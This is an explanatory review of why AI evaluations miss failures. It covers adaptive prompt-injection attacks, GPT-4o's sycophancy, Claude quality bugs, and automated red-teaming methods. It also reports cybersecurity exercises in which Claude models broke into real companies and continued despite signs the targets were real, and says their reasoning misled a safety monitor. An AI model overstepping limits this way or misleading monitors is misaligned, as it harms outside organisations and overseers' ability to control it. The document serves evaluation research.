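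The same thing had happened in research on image classifiers. An attacker can alter an image slightly so that a program mistakes it for something else, and researchers proposed many defences against this. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting such images. Nasr and colleagues write that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences, citing later re-evaluations including those by Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner in 2018 and by Florian Tramèr and others in 2020. Training on a fixed set of altered images failed in much the same way as training on a fixed set of prompts. The exception was training that continually searched for new attacks, which gave some real protection against the kinds of attack it searched for.

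Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) found similar weaknesses in defences for language models. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they used adaptive attacks to bypass all eight defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50%.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li compared a single attempt with a series of attempts while keeping everything else the same. They had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios. The attacker could read each reply and change its approach, but the defending model treated every message as a new conversation. When they scored only the attacker's first message, 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded. Over 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0% succeeded.

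Some of this increase may come from having more attempts. If each of 15 messages independently had a 1% chance of success, about 14% of attacks would succeed at least once (1 − 0.99^15), even if the attacker learned nothing along the way. With a 0.5% chance per message, about 7% would. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much adaptation helped. That may not matter much to someone deciding whether a system is safe to release, because real attackers can also try more than once, and a test that scores one message per attack will make the system look safer than it is.

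The choice of scenarios also affected the results. Attackers had similar overall success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. A developer who left out that scenario would have missed one of Opus's worst weaknesses.

### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues chose their 12 defences to cover a range of techniques, so the failure of all 12 is some evidence that the problem is common. The next four cases, by contrast, are well documented because something went wrong. They can help to show why evaluations miss serious problems, but they can't show how often this happens.

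In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it had expected the update to be fairly subtle. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI now thinks that together these changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

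Before release, OpenAI tested the model on sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, and had experts talk to it. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned malicious users. It then gave the model to a small number of ordinary users and compared their reactions with those to the existing version. The model did well on the questions, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the experts said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

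The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published principles for its models discouraged it. Yet none of the tests required for release measured it. The trial with users could not make up for the missing test, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the company had used in training, so a model that had learned to get approval would do well in it. As in the leap-year example, the same mistaken belief affected both the system and the oracle.

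Cost is a poor explanation for the lack of sycophancy evaluations in OpenAI's release process, since the company was adding them within a week of the rollback. Incentives are harder to rule out. A company has commercial reasons to release a model that users like, and OpenAI would probably have made the same decision whether it trusted the ratings or just wanted to launch. Its own account supports the explanation that it trusted them, but a company's account of its own motives is weak evidence.

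Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the measurements looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Volunteers who like flattery may not complain about it, so these trials will help most if OpenAI asks about more than whether they enjoyed using the model.

### Degraded answers from Claude

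In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some of their answers worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that complaints at first looked like normal variation in performance.

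Users noticed that Claude's output had degraded before Anthropic's evaluations detected it. One bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for the detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs. Willison (2025), in the blog post *Anthropic*, quotes the company's later explanation that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

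An invented example shows how an evaluation can miss a bug. Suppose the bug disrupts 2% of a model's answers, and the model recovers half the time. On a benchmark of 500 questions, about five final answers will be wrong because of the bug. If the model normally gets 80% right, its score will vary by about nine questions (one standard deviation) from run to run by chance, so nobody will notice a drop of five. But if the service handles a million requests a day, the bug will disrupt 20,000 of them.

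Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, which makes thorough testing more work, since an evaluation on one kind may miss a fault on another. The company's privacy rules, a deliberate choice that benefits users, also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the bugs appeared. But the extra work and the privacy rules don't fully explain the delay. The evaluations were suited to measuring what a model could do, and a high score was weak evidence that nearly every user was getting the model's normal performance.

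A second episode, in spring 2026, gives better evidence that the choice of evaluations mattered. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's programming tool. In one, engineers added an instruction telling the model to keep its replies short, after several weeks of testing showed no drop in any of the evaluations they ran. When users complained, the engineers ran a broader set, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it. The engineers had missed the drop at least partly because of which evaluations they ran first.

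Another change was supposed to make the tool clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug made it keep clearing the reasoning on every turn after that. The change passed code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. People often leave a programming session and come back to it, but most tests run without a long pause. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the same version as the public.

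In the remaining case, the tests were accurate, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the loss of capability. The tests had shown that reducing the model's default thinking time made it much faster and slightly less capable. Anthropic made the change, users disliked it, and the company reversed it about a month later.

### Cybersecurity tests connected to the internet

Before releasing its models, Anthropic tests how well they can break into computers. In one kind of exercise, a model has to get into a machine on a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, built some of these exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and both companies believed this.

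Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that, after a misunderstanding between two companies, the exercises ran on machines with a working internet connection and some models attacked real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

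The companies' mistaken belief that the models had no way out explains the open connection better than the effort of checking for one does. Trying to reach an outside website from each machine would have taken little effort. Anthropic began reviewing records of its tests on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment, and had found the first three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The companies had the evidence for months, but their belief gave them little reason to search it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic was initially able to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

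The models' behaviour was a separate failure, and Anthropic's tests had not predicted that either. In September, Anthropic reported in a longer assessment that its testers had never tried an exercise that had no solution within its limits and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A more plausible explanation here is that there are too many possible combinations of conditions to test them all, and this one may not have stood out before the incidents.

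A decision made during training may also have contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible instead of getting around the obstacle. The other left these out and did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, which check for unwanted behaviour, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. As with GPT-4o, the developer gave more weight to people's enthusiasm for using the model than to a weak warning, and wanting to release a more appealing product may have made the warning easier to discount.

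Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was also mistaken. In July, it described them as mostly an operational failure, because the models' written reasoning described everything around them as simulated. It withdrew that interpretation in September, after researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and gave it clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

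The model's reasoning misled an automated monitor in the same way. When Anthropic gave one of its monitors the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. Without the model's reasoning in the record, it flagged about 50%. The monitor, serving as an oracle, accepted dangerous actions because the system under test had described them as harmless.

Anthropic has since added tests based on the incidents. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so the results may not predict how they would treat real targets. The company says that other gaps in its tests are likely to remain.

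### Uber's test car and jaywalkers

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's software had not been designed to consider jaywalking pedestrians.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds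 before impact, then held off braking for one second because Uber had introduced a delay to avoid violent reactions to false alarms.

Uber knew that people crossed roads outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, their human supervisors routinely met jaywalkers, and the supervisors' training included practice with motorised dummies. The software could sometimes predict that someone would cross between crosswalks, if it consistently recognised the person as a pedestrian and tracked their movement. In the fatal case, it failed to recognise the jaywalker, which may be why earlier encounters had not exposed the danger.

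Uber was also still testing the car. It expected the software to make mistakes and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to correct them. According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was that the operator was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. If she had been watching the road, she would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

The more important mistaken belief was therefore that operators would stay alert. Uber had evidence against it. In the 11 months to February 2018, the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it checked the videos infrequently. It nevertheless went from two people per car to one in autumn 2017, which allowed it to test more cars. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. These decisions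 suggest that cost and the wish to test faster mattered at least as much as a failure to imagine jaywalkers.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also changed the software to predict jaywalking and to remember an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The simulation is good evidence that the changes would have prevented this crash, but Uber chose some of them after learning how the old software had failed.

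## Property-based and metamorphic testing

After a failure, developers often write a test that repeats it, much as Uber replayed the Tempe crash with its new software. That test guards against one known failure, and somebody still has to think of the next one. In a property-based test, the developer states a rule that every valid input must satisfy, and a program generates inputs and checks the rule on each. Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* (2019) traces the method to QuickCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell. Hypothesis, a similar library for Python, came out in 2015, and most recent research uses it.

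### From a property to a failing input

Suppose a developer has written a function that sorts a list of numbers. An ordinary test might check that it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. A property-based test takes four steps:

1. The developer states a property, such as "the output is in order", meaning that no number is smaller than the one before it.
2. The developer writes a generator, the code that produces inputs. Here it makes lists of whole numbers of various lengths.
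3. The library runs the function on many generated lists and checks the property each time. Hypothesis tries 100 by default.
4. If a list fails, the library shrinks it, which means simplifying it for as long as it still fails.

*Property-based testing in Python* (De Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last step with an addition function that wrongly subtracts whenever its first number is above 10,000. The test checks the property that x + y equals y + x. Hypothesis might first find a failure with two enormous numbers, but it reports 10001 and 1, which shows almost exactly where the fault lies. A function that multiplied its inputs would pass this test, since 3 × 4 equals 4 × 3.

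Sorting has a similar trap. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, describe a faulty sort that takes the first number in the list, puts the smaller numbers before it and the larger ones after it, then does the same with each part. It loses any other number equal to the one it took, so it turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. Whether a test detects this depends on the property:

| Property | Result for the faulty sort |
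|---|---|
| The output is in order. | Passes |
| The output is in order and contains the same values as the input, ignoring repeats. | Passes |
| The output is in order and contains each value as often as the input does. | Fails |

Testers can easily settle for a property that is too weak. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent examples of good properties, including that sorting should preserve the set of values. A set ignores repeats, so that check would miss a sorting function that drops duplicate values.

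Even the strictest property finds nothing unless the generator produces lists with repeats. If the generator draws ten numbers at random between 1 and a million, only about one list in 22,000 contains a repeat, and a run of 100 lists will almost certainly pass. If it draws them between 1 and 10, nearly every list contains a repeat. A developer who never thought about repeated numbers has no reason to prefer the smaller range.

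For the shop's assistant, the property might be that no reply contains a name, address or item from another customer's order. A program can check this, at least when the assistant repeats the details word for word. The developers no longer have to guess which request will cause a leak. But if the generator builds every conversation from English sentences, thousands of passing tests provide no evidence about whether the assistant leaks details in Spanish.

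### Comparisons with ordinary tests

Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, planted small faults in 40 projects and ran the projects' existing tests. On average, a property-based test found about 50 times as many of the faults as a unit test, an ordinary test of one small piece of code.

Counting faults found per test makes property-based testing look better than it is, because a property-based test runs many inputs and a unit test often runs one. *Teralizer* (2025) gives the example of a function that removes the minus sign from a number. A planted fault makes it turn positive numbers negative, so 5 becomes −5. A unit test that checks only zero will pass, while a property-based test that tries many numbers soon fails. If a property-based test runs 100 inputs and finds 50 times as many faults as a unit test that runs one, it finds half as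 many per input.

Computers can run many inputs quickly, so the developer's time matters more than the number of inputs. Property-based tests take more of the developer's time. In *Property-Based Testing in Practice*, Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues (2024) interviewed experienced users at the trading firm Jane Street and heard in 16 of the 30 interviews that writing properties slowed the work down. The developers tended to use the method where a good property was easy to find, such as when they could compare new code with an older version that did the same job. If developers elsewhere do the same, the 50-fold figure partly reflects where they chose to write such tests. A better comparison would give two groups of developers the same code and the same number of hours.

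The interviews provide some evidence that property-based testing finds failures its users hadn't foreseen. In ten of them, developers said property-based tests had found bugs their other methods missed. But most of these developers already liked the method, and the interviewers and the two co-authors who sat in and asked their own questions were all researchers in the field.

Running a property-based test for longer usually adds little. Of the faults that Ravi and Coblenz's property-based tests found, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs. Once a generator has produced its common kinds of input, the developer will probably gain more by changing the generator or the property.

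### Properties written by language models

Thinking of properties is hard, so researchers have used language models to do it. Maaz and colleagues had an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 read the code and documentation of 100 popular Python packages, write properties, run the tests and report what looked like bugs. It produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% valid and 32% both valid and worth reporting to the package's maintainers.

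The 50 reports came from the four-fifths that a model had scored highest, so the share of correct reports among all 984 was probably lower. If every report in the bottom fifth was wrong, the share would be about 45%. The reviewers often disagreed before they discussed their verdicts, which shows how hard it can be to say whether surprising behaviour is a bug.

Some of the reported bugs were real. A function in NumPy, a library for numerical work, sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that contains none, and the maintainers accepted a fix. Other reports came from a wrong guess about what the code was for. In one library, the agent found a class called LookupDict, built on Python's standard dictionary, and tested whether it behaved like a dictionary. It didn't, but the maintainer had told another user in 2022 that it wasn't meant to.

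In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) went beyond Python libraries and used the same agent, with the newer Claude Opus 5, to test ten programs, including databases, compilers and the software that runs language models. They filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers have confirmed 109, rejected three and not yet answered the rest. Other people had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, and the other 65 were new.

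A model and then people had heavily filtered those 180 reports. In a separate sample of 30 unfiltered failures from the agent's tests, only nine were real bugs.

One confirmed bug was in the database ArangoDB, whose text-replacement function returned "null" with a warning when given an empty string, instead of returning an empty string. Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, hangs or similar breakdowns. The others concerned wrong results, which a test can detect only if somebody has stated what the right result looks like.

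This is the main difference from fuzzers, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs and mostly check for crashes. On two compilers, the fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes, the fuzzer GrayC found 4, and the agent's tests found 4 that neither fuzzer had found. On PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, the agent and one fuzzer found the same single crash. These counts are too small to show how often the methods find the same crashes, but a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would have accepted ArangoDB's "null".

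### Where the properties come from

Naziri and colleagues estimate that 78% of the agent's tests check properties stated in documentation and 14% check properties stated in code. Testing what somebody has already written down is useful because the earlier study of ten Java libraries found that developers leave many documented behaviours untested. But the agent may not test requirements that the documentation never mentions.

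Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, compared the two sources on 25 applications that AI agents had built from written product requirements. One testing agent, also running Claude Opus 5, had to write down properties from the requirements before it could look at the code. Another saw only the code. A model that didn't know which agent had written which test then grouped the failing tests into 169 apparent bugs:

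| Found by | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Both agents | 70 |
| Only the agent that began with the requirements | 56 |
| Only the agent that saw just the code | 43 |

The agent that began with the requirements was better at finding wrong calculations, outdated information and steps that happened out of order. The agent that saw only the code found more places where the code accepted malformed or oversized inputs. The two agents' instructions also differed in other ways, so the source of the properties may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that buggy code can mislead models that write tests from it.

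### What generators leave out

To measure what such agents miss, Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. They chose bugs that break a documented rule but that ordinary random inputs almost never trigger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best in their tests, finding 83.4%. In Shukla and colleagues' later experiment, Claude Opus 5 found 321 of the 365, or 88%, when it started with the documentation. These figures don't show what share of real bugs the method would find, because Jing and colleagues left out bugs that a property-based test couldn't detect.

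In 31% of a sample of the failures, the agent had told Hypothesis to discard certain generated inputs, which were the ones that triggered the bug. In another 31%, the generator's range of values didn't include the trigger. In both cases, the agent wrote a property-based test but missed the bug because of its assumptions about which inputs were sensible.

Discarding inputs is often necessary, because a failure on an invalid input is usually a false alarm. It becomes a problem when the test treats every input the program rejects as invalid. One test that Naziri and colleagues describe sends generated queries to a database and ignores any the database rejects, so it would miss a bug that made the database reject a valid query. In another case, the agent reported a failure in PyTorch, but its final test no longer generated the input that had caused it, so someone who kept only the test would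 have lost the bug.

A developer at Jane Street told Goldstein and colleagues about a bug that reached published code because the generator never produced the case the developer had in mind. Eleven of the 30 interviewees said they didn't think as hard as they should about whether their tests were effective. Three of the 11 had seen a property catch a couple of bugs and decided it needed no further improvement. Others checked their tests by looking through some of the generated inputs, or by planting bugs in their code to see whether the tests would find them.

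An agent may also stop too soon. When Jing and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 only to write a failing test, it usually stopped after exposing one bug, and it found just 39.3% of the bugs overall. When they told it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation, it found about 81%. The model could already write the missing tests, but the first prompt didn't ask for them.

### Relations between outputs

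A tester can check that a list is in order without knowing the correct answer in advance, but there is often no similar rule for checking a single output from a language model. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and two colleagues proposed in 1998, compares outputs from related inputs. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the example of squaring a number, where 7 and −7 should give the same result even if the tester doesn't know what that result should be.

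The shop's developers could write relations like these, starting from a request for a neighbour's order that the assistant correctly refuses:

| Change to the conversation | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Translate the request into Spanish. | The assistant still refuses. |
| Spread the request over four messages. | The assistant still refuses. |
| Log in as the person who placed the order. | The assistant now gives the details. |

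The developers can apply each relation to every request they already have. With 100 English requests and ten other languages, the translation relation gives them 1,000 new tests, and a program can do the translating. An assistant that refuses everybody would satisfy the other two relations but fail the last one.

A relation can hold even when both outputs are wrong. If the assistant leaks the order in both English and Spanish, its behaviour is consistent. The shop's developers know that the assistant should refuse, so they should check that both replies are refusals, not just that they match. Comparison alone is more useful when the developers don't know the right answer. They may be unsure whether a damaged parcel qualifies for a refund, but they can be confident that the decision shouldn't depend on the customer's surname.

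Someone also has to think of the change to make to the input. A team that never considered other languages won't write a relation about translation, though it may find one in a catalogue. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 relations from 44 papers, including one that involves translating some of the words into other languages.

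An earlier aid of this kind was CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. It gives testers a list of abilities that a language program should have, such as understanding negation, and several kinds of test for each. Some of these tests check that an irrelevant change to the input doesn't affect the answer. In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people who didn't. The programs they tested were far weaker than current models, but the result suggests that a list of things to try can help testers who would otherwise rely on their own ideas.

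### When two inputs mean the same thing

Cho and colleagues ran 36 of their 191 metamorphic relations on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all now old models. Across about 560,000 tests, the models violated the relations 18% of the time on average. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It correctly answered that there was no clear connection, but changed its answer when the researchers paraphrased the input. They could tell from the change that something was wrong without knowing which answer was right.

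The researchers checked 937 of the apparent failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real; the rest were false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool they used, reports that false alarms ranged from none to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. A paraphrase or a misspelling can change what a sentence means, and the model is then right to change its answer. Two answers can also differ in wording and both be acceptable. Terragni points out that the program used to score the similarity of two answers becomes part of the oracle.

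Tests of refusals can produce an even higher share of false alarms with newer models. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) began with 97 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each refused more than 95% of them. The researchers then altered the requests in seven ways to make 1,836 new ones and gave these to both models. Automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but appeared to comply with the altered one.

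People then checked whether the altered request was still harmful in the same way and whether the model had complied. Only 19 of the 312 cases passed both checks, so a report that relied on the automated judges would have counted about 16 times as many failures. People reviewed only the cases the judges had flagged and would have missed any harmful answer that a judge mistook for a refusal, so the 19 confirmed failures are not an estimate of the total.

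The 19 still matter because they contradicted six of the nine claims in the companies' safety documents that the researchers could test this way. Testing only the original requests would have made both models look almost faultless.

### Testing combinations

A relation usually changes one thing at a time, but some failures appear only when two or more things change together. The shop's assistant might handle a Spanish request and a four-message request, but leak when a four-message request is in Spanish. If the developers list five features of a conversation, or factors, and pick four values for each, there are 4^5, or 1,024, possible combinations. The 16 tests below cover every pair of values from different factors. Each cell gives the customer's tone, who the customer claims to be and what the customer wants to know about the order.

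| | 1 message | 2 messages | 4 messages | 8 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | Polite, neighbour, address | Angry, spouse, contents | Tearful, courier, price | Joking, police, date |
| **Spanish** | Angry, courier, date | Polite, police, price | Joking, neighbour, contents | Tearful, spouse, address |
| **Chinese** | Tearful, police, contents | Joking, courier, address | Polite, spouse, date | Angry, neighbour, price |
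| **Arabic** | Joking, spouse, price | Tearful, neighbour, date | Angry, police, address | Polite, courier, contents |

Any two factors have 16 pairs of values, and each test covers only one of them, so at least 16 tests are needed. Five factors form ten pairs of factors, which gives 160 pairs of values. Each test covers ten of these, and no pair of values appears twice in the table. Testers call such a set of tests a covering array, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several tools that construct them.

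One of the 16 tests will trigger a leak that happens in every four-message Spanish conversation, but none will trigger a leak that happens only when the customer also claims to be the spouse. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that an array that covers pairs leaves the remaining factors unconstrained. These 16 tests cover 160 of the 640 combinations of values from three factors, and covering all 640 would take at least 64 tests. Testing all 1,024 combinations would still miss a leak that happens only in Hindi, because the developers didn't put Hindi on the list.

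In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much such arrays miss when used to test models that answer questions about pictures. They degraded the pictures in five ways, such as blurring, and altered the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 40 tests with a single change and 400 that combined a picture change with a question change, and they ran all of them on 1,500 questions. Two people checked 300 of the altered questions and agreed that every one kept its meaning.

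For two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the researchers examined the questions that a model answered correctly in all 40 single-change tests. The models failed at least one of the 400 combined tests on between 26% and 29% of these questions, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests overall. In one case, a model correctly answered "black" when the researchers either slightly blurred the picture or garbled a few letters of the question, but answered "brown" when they did both. About 90% of the failures happened again when the researchers repeated the test, so random variation doesn't explain most of them.

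Wan and Wang then asked how many of the affected questions a tester would find with only 25 combined tests per question. They treated the kind and strength of each change as four factors, and 25 is the fewest tests that can cover every pair of values from different factors.

| How the tester chooses 25 of the 400 tests | Affected questions found |
|---|---|
| A covering array for pairs | 53–57% |
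| The strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| The combinations that most often broke other models | About 80% |

The covering array did worst because many failures depended on more than two of the factors. Starting with the strongest changes, a reasonable guess about where models fail, worked fairly well. Ordering the tests by the other models' failures worked better, even on pictures not used to choose the order. The four models were all fairly small and may share weaknesses that larger ones don't have, so a tester would need to check that the order still works before relying on it for a different kind of model.

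## Automated adversaries

In the tests with degraded pictures, the best order for trying combinations was based on earlier failures. Automated adversaries use results more directly, using the outcome of each test to choose the next. Testers have long searched ordinary programs for crashes this way, and researchers now use similar methods to red-team language models.

### Fuzzing

Besides watching for crashes, a coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches. It works in a loop:

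1. The fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs.
2. It picks one and changes it at random, for instance by replacing a letter.
3. It runs the program on the changed input.
4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer reports the input. If the input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and can build on it later.
5. It goes back to step 2.

Suppose a program crashes only when somebody enters the discount code SALE, and it checks the four letters one at a time. A random string of four capital letters has a 1 in 456,976 chance of being right. But a correct first letter makes the program check the second, which runs part of the program that hasn't run before, so the fuzzer keeps that input. If the fuzzer always changes one random letter of its best input so far, each try has a 1 in 104 chance of getting the next letter right, and it needs about 416 tries on average to find all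 four. Nobody has to suspect beforehand that SALE causes trouble. But if the program compared all four letters at once, a partly correct code wouldn't run anything new, and the fuzzer would have to guess the whole code at random.

Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers on open-source software for free. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) says the service has reported tens of thousands of bugs since 2016. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* points out that serious bugs can still survive years of fuzzing. One reason is that a fuzzer reaches a program through a harness, a short piece of code that passes the fuzzer's inputs to a chosen part of the program. If the harness never reaches a function, the fuzzer won't find the bugs in it, however long it runs.

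FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* lists 62 vulnerabilities in 26 open-source projects, most of them found by auditing OSS-Fuzz harnesses. After that count, FuzzingBrain repaired some broken harnesses, which exposed two more bugs, including a 25-year-old flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Google had earlier used language models to write new harnesses, which helped OSS-Fuzz cover more than 370,000 additional lines of code and find 26 bugs. SC Media reports that Google said it could not have found these bugs without the new harnesses. One of them was another OpenSSL flaw, about two decades old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. With fuzzers, developers no longer had to guess which inputs would fail, but somebody still had to decide which code to test.

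### Attacker, target, judge and search rule

A language model runs much the same code whether it refuses a request or leaks an address, so code coverage says little about whether a prompt is getting closer to a failure. Automated red-teaming needs another signal, and usually gets it from a score for the reply. It has four parts:

- The target is the system under test.
- The attacker, usually another language model, writes prompts for it.
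- The judge scores how bad each reply is.
- The search rule uses the scores to decide what the attacker tries next.

The attacker is therefore a generator and the judge is an oracle. In *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of more than 120 papers, Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025) also treat red-teaming as a search problem. They note that automated searches scale well but often lack diversity. The diversity of a search depends a great deal on its search rule.

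### Reinforcement learning and repeated attacks

In an early experiment, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to write opening questions for a chatbot based on the same model. A smaller model judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. Gopher wrote half a million questions without any training as an attacker, and 3.7% of them got offensive replies.

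The researchers then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning. It wrote questions, the judge scored the replies, and training made questions like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the most successful version, over 40% of questions got an offensive reply. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible often drew offensive replies, and the score did not reward the attacker for finding other kinds of questions.

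The trained attacker's success rate was more than ten times higher, but a developer would learn more from the untrained attacker's 18,444 successes, which included questions about embarrassing moments, life's biggest mistakes and favourite things, as well as invisibility.

To limit the repetition, the researchers penalised the attacker for moving away from its original way of writing. With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied and effective as those that people had been paid to write for an existing dataset. The penalty only makes it harder for the attacker to settle on one attack, and doesn't reward it for finding new ones.

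Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, rewarded novelty directly. Their attacker gets some starting text *z* and writes a prompt *x*, to which the target replies *y*. Training tries to maximise the average value of

R(y) − β·KL(π, π_ref) − λ_E·log π(x|z) + λ₁·B₁(x) + λ₂·B₂(x)

Here β and the λs are weights that the researchers choose, and the terms mean the following:

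- R(y) is the judge's score for how toxic the reply is.
- KL(π, π_ref) measures how far the attacker π has moved from the original model π_ref. Subtracting it discourages gibberish.
- −log π(x|z) is large when the attacker was unlikely to write *x*, so it rewards randomness.
- B₁(x) is minus the overlap in wording between *x* and the attacker's earlier prompts.
- B₂(x) is minus their similarity in meaning, as estimated by a separate model.

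Hong and colleagues set λ₁ and λ₂ to 1. If we ignore the two middle terms, a familiar prompt that scores 0.9 for toxicity, with an overlap of 0.8 with earlier prompts and a similarity of 0.9, would, for example, get a total of 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.8. A new prompt that scores only 0.6, with an overlap of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.3, would get 0.1. The attacker therefore gets a higher reward for trying something new, even though the familiar prompt scores higher for toxicity. Randomness alone wouldn't achieve this, because an attacker can switch at random among a few old attacks. In the experiments, more random sampling increased variety, but by much less than the full set of rewards did.

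The attacker was a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, a tiny model even in 2024. Against two models trained to follow instructions, novelty rewards produced more varied and more successful attacks than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Hong and colleagues then tried Llama 2, whose developers had reported no toxic replies on a standard set of prompts. They found 196 prompts that led to replies the judge classified as toxic.

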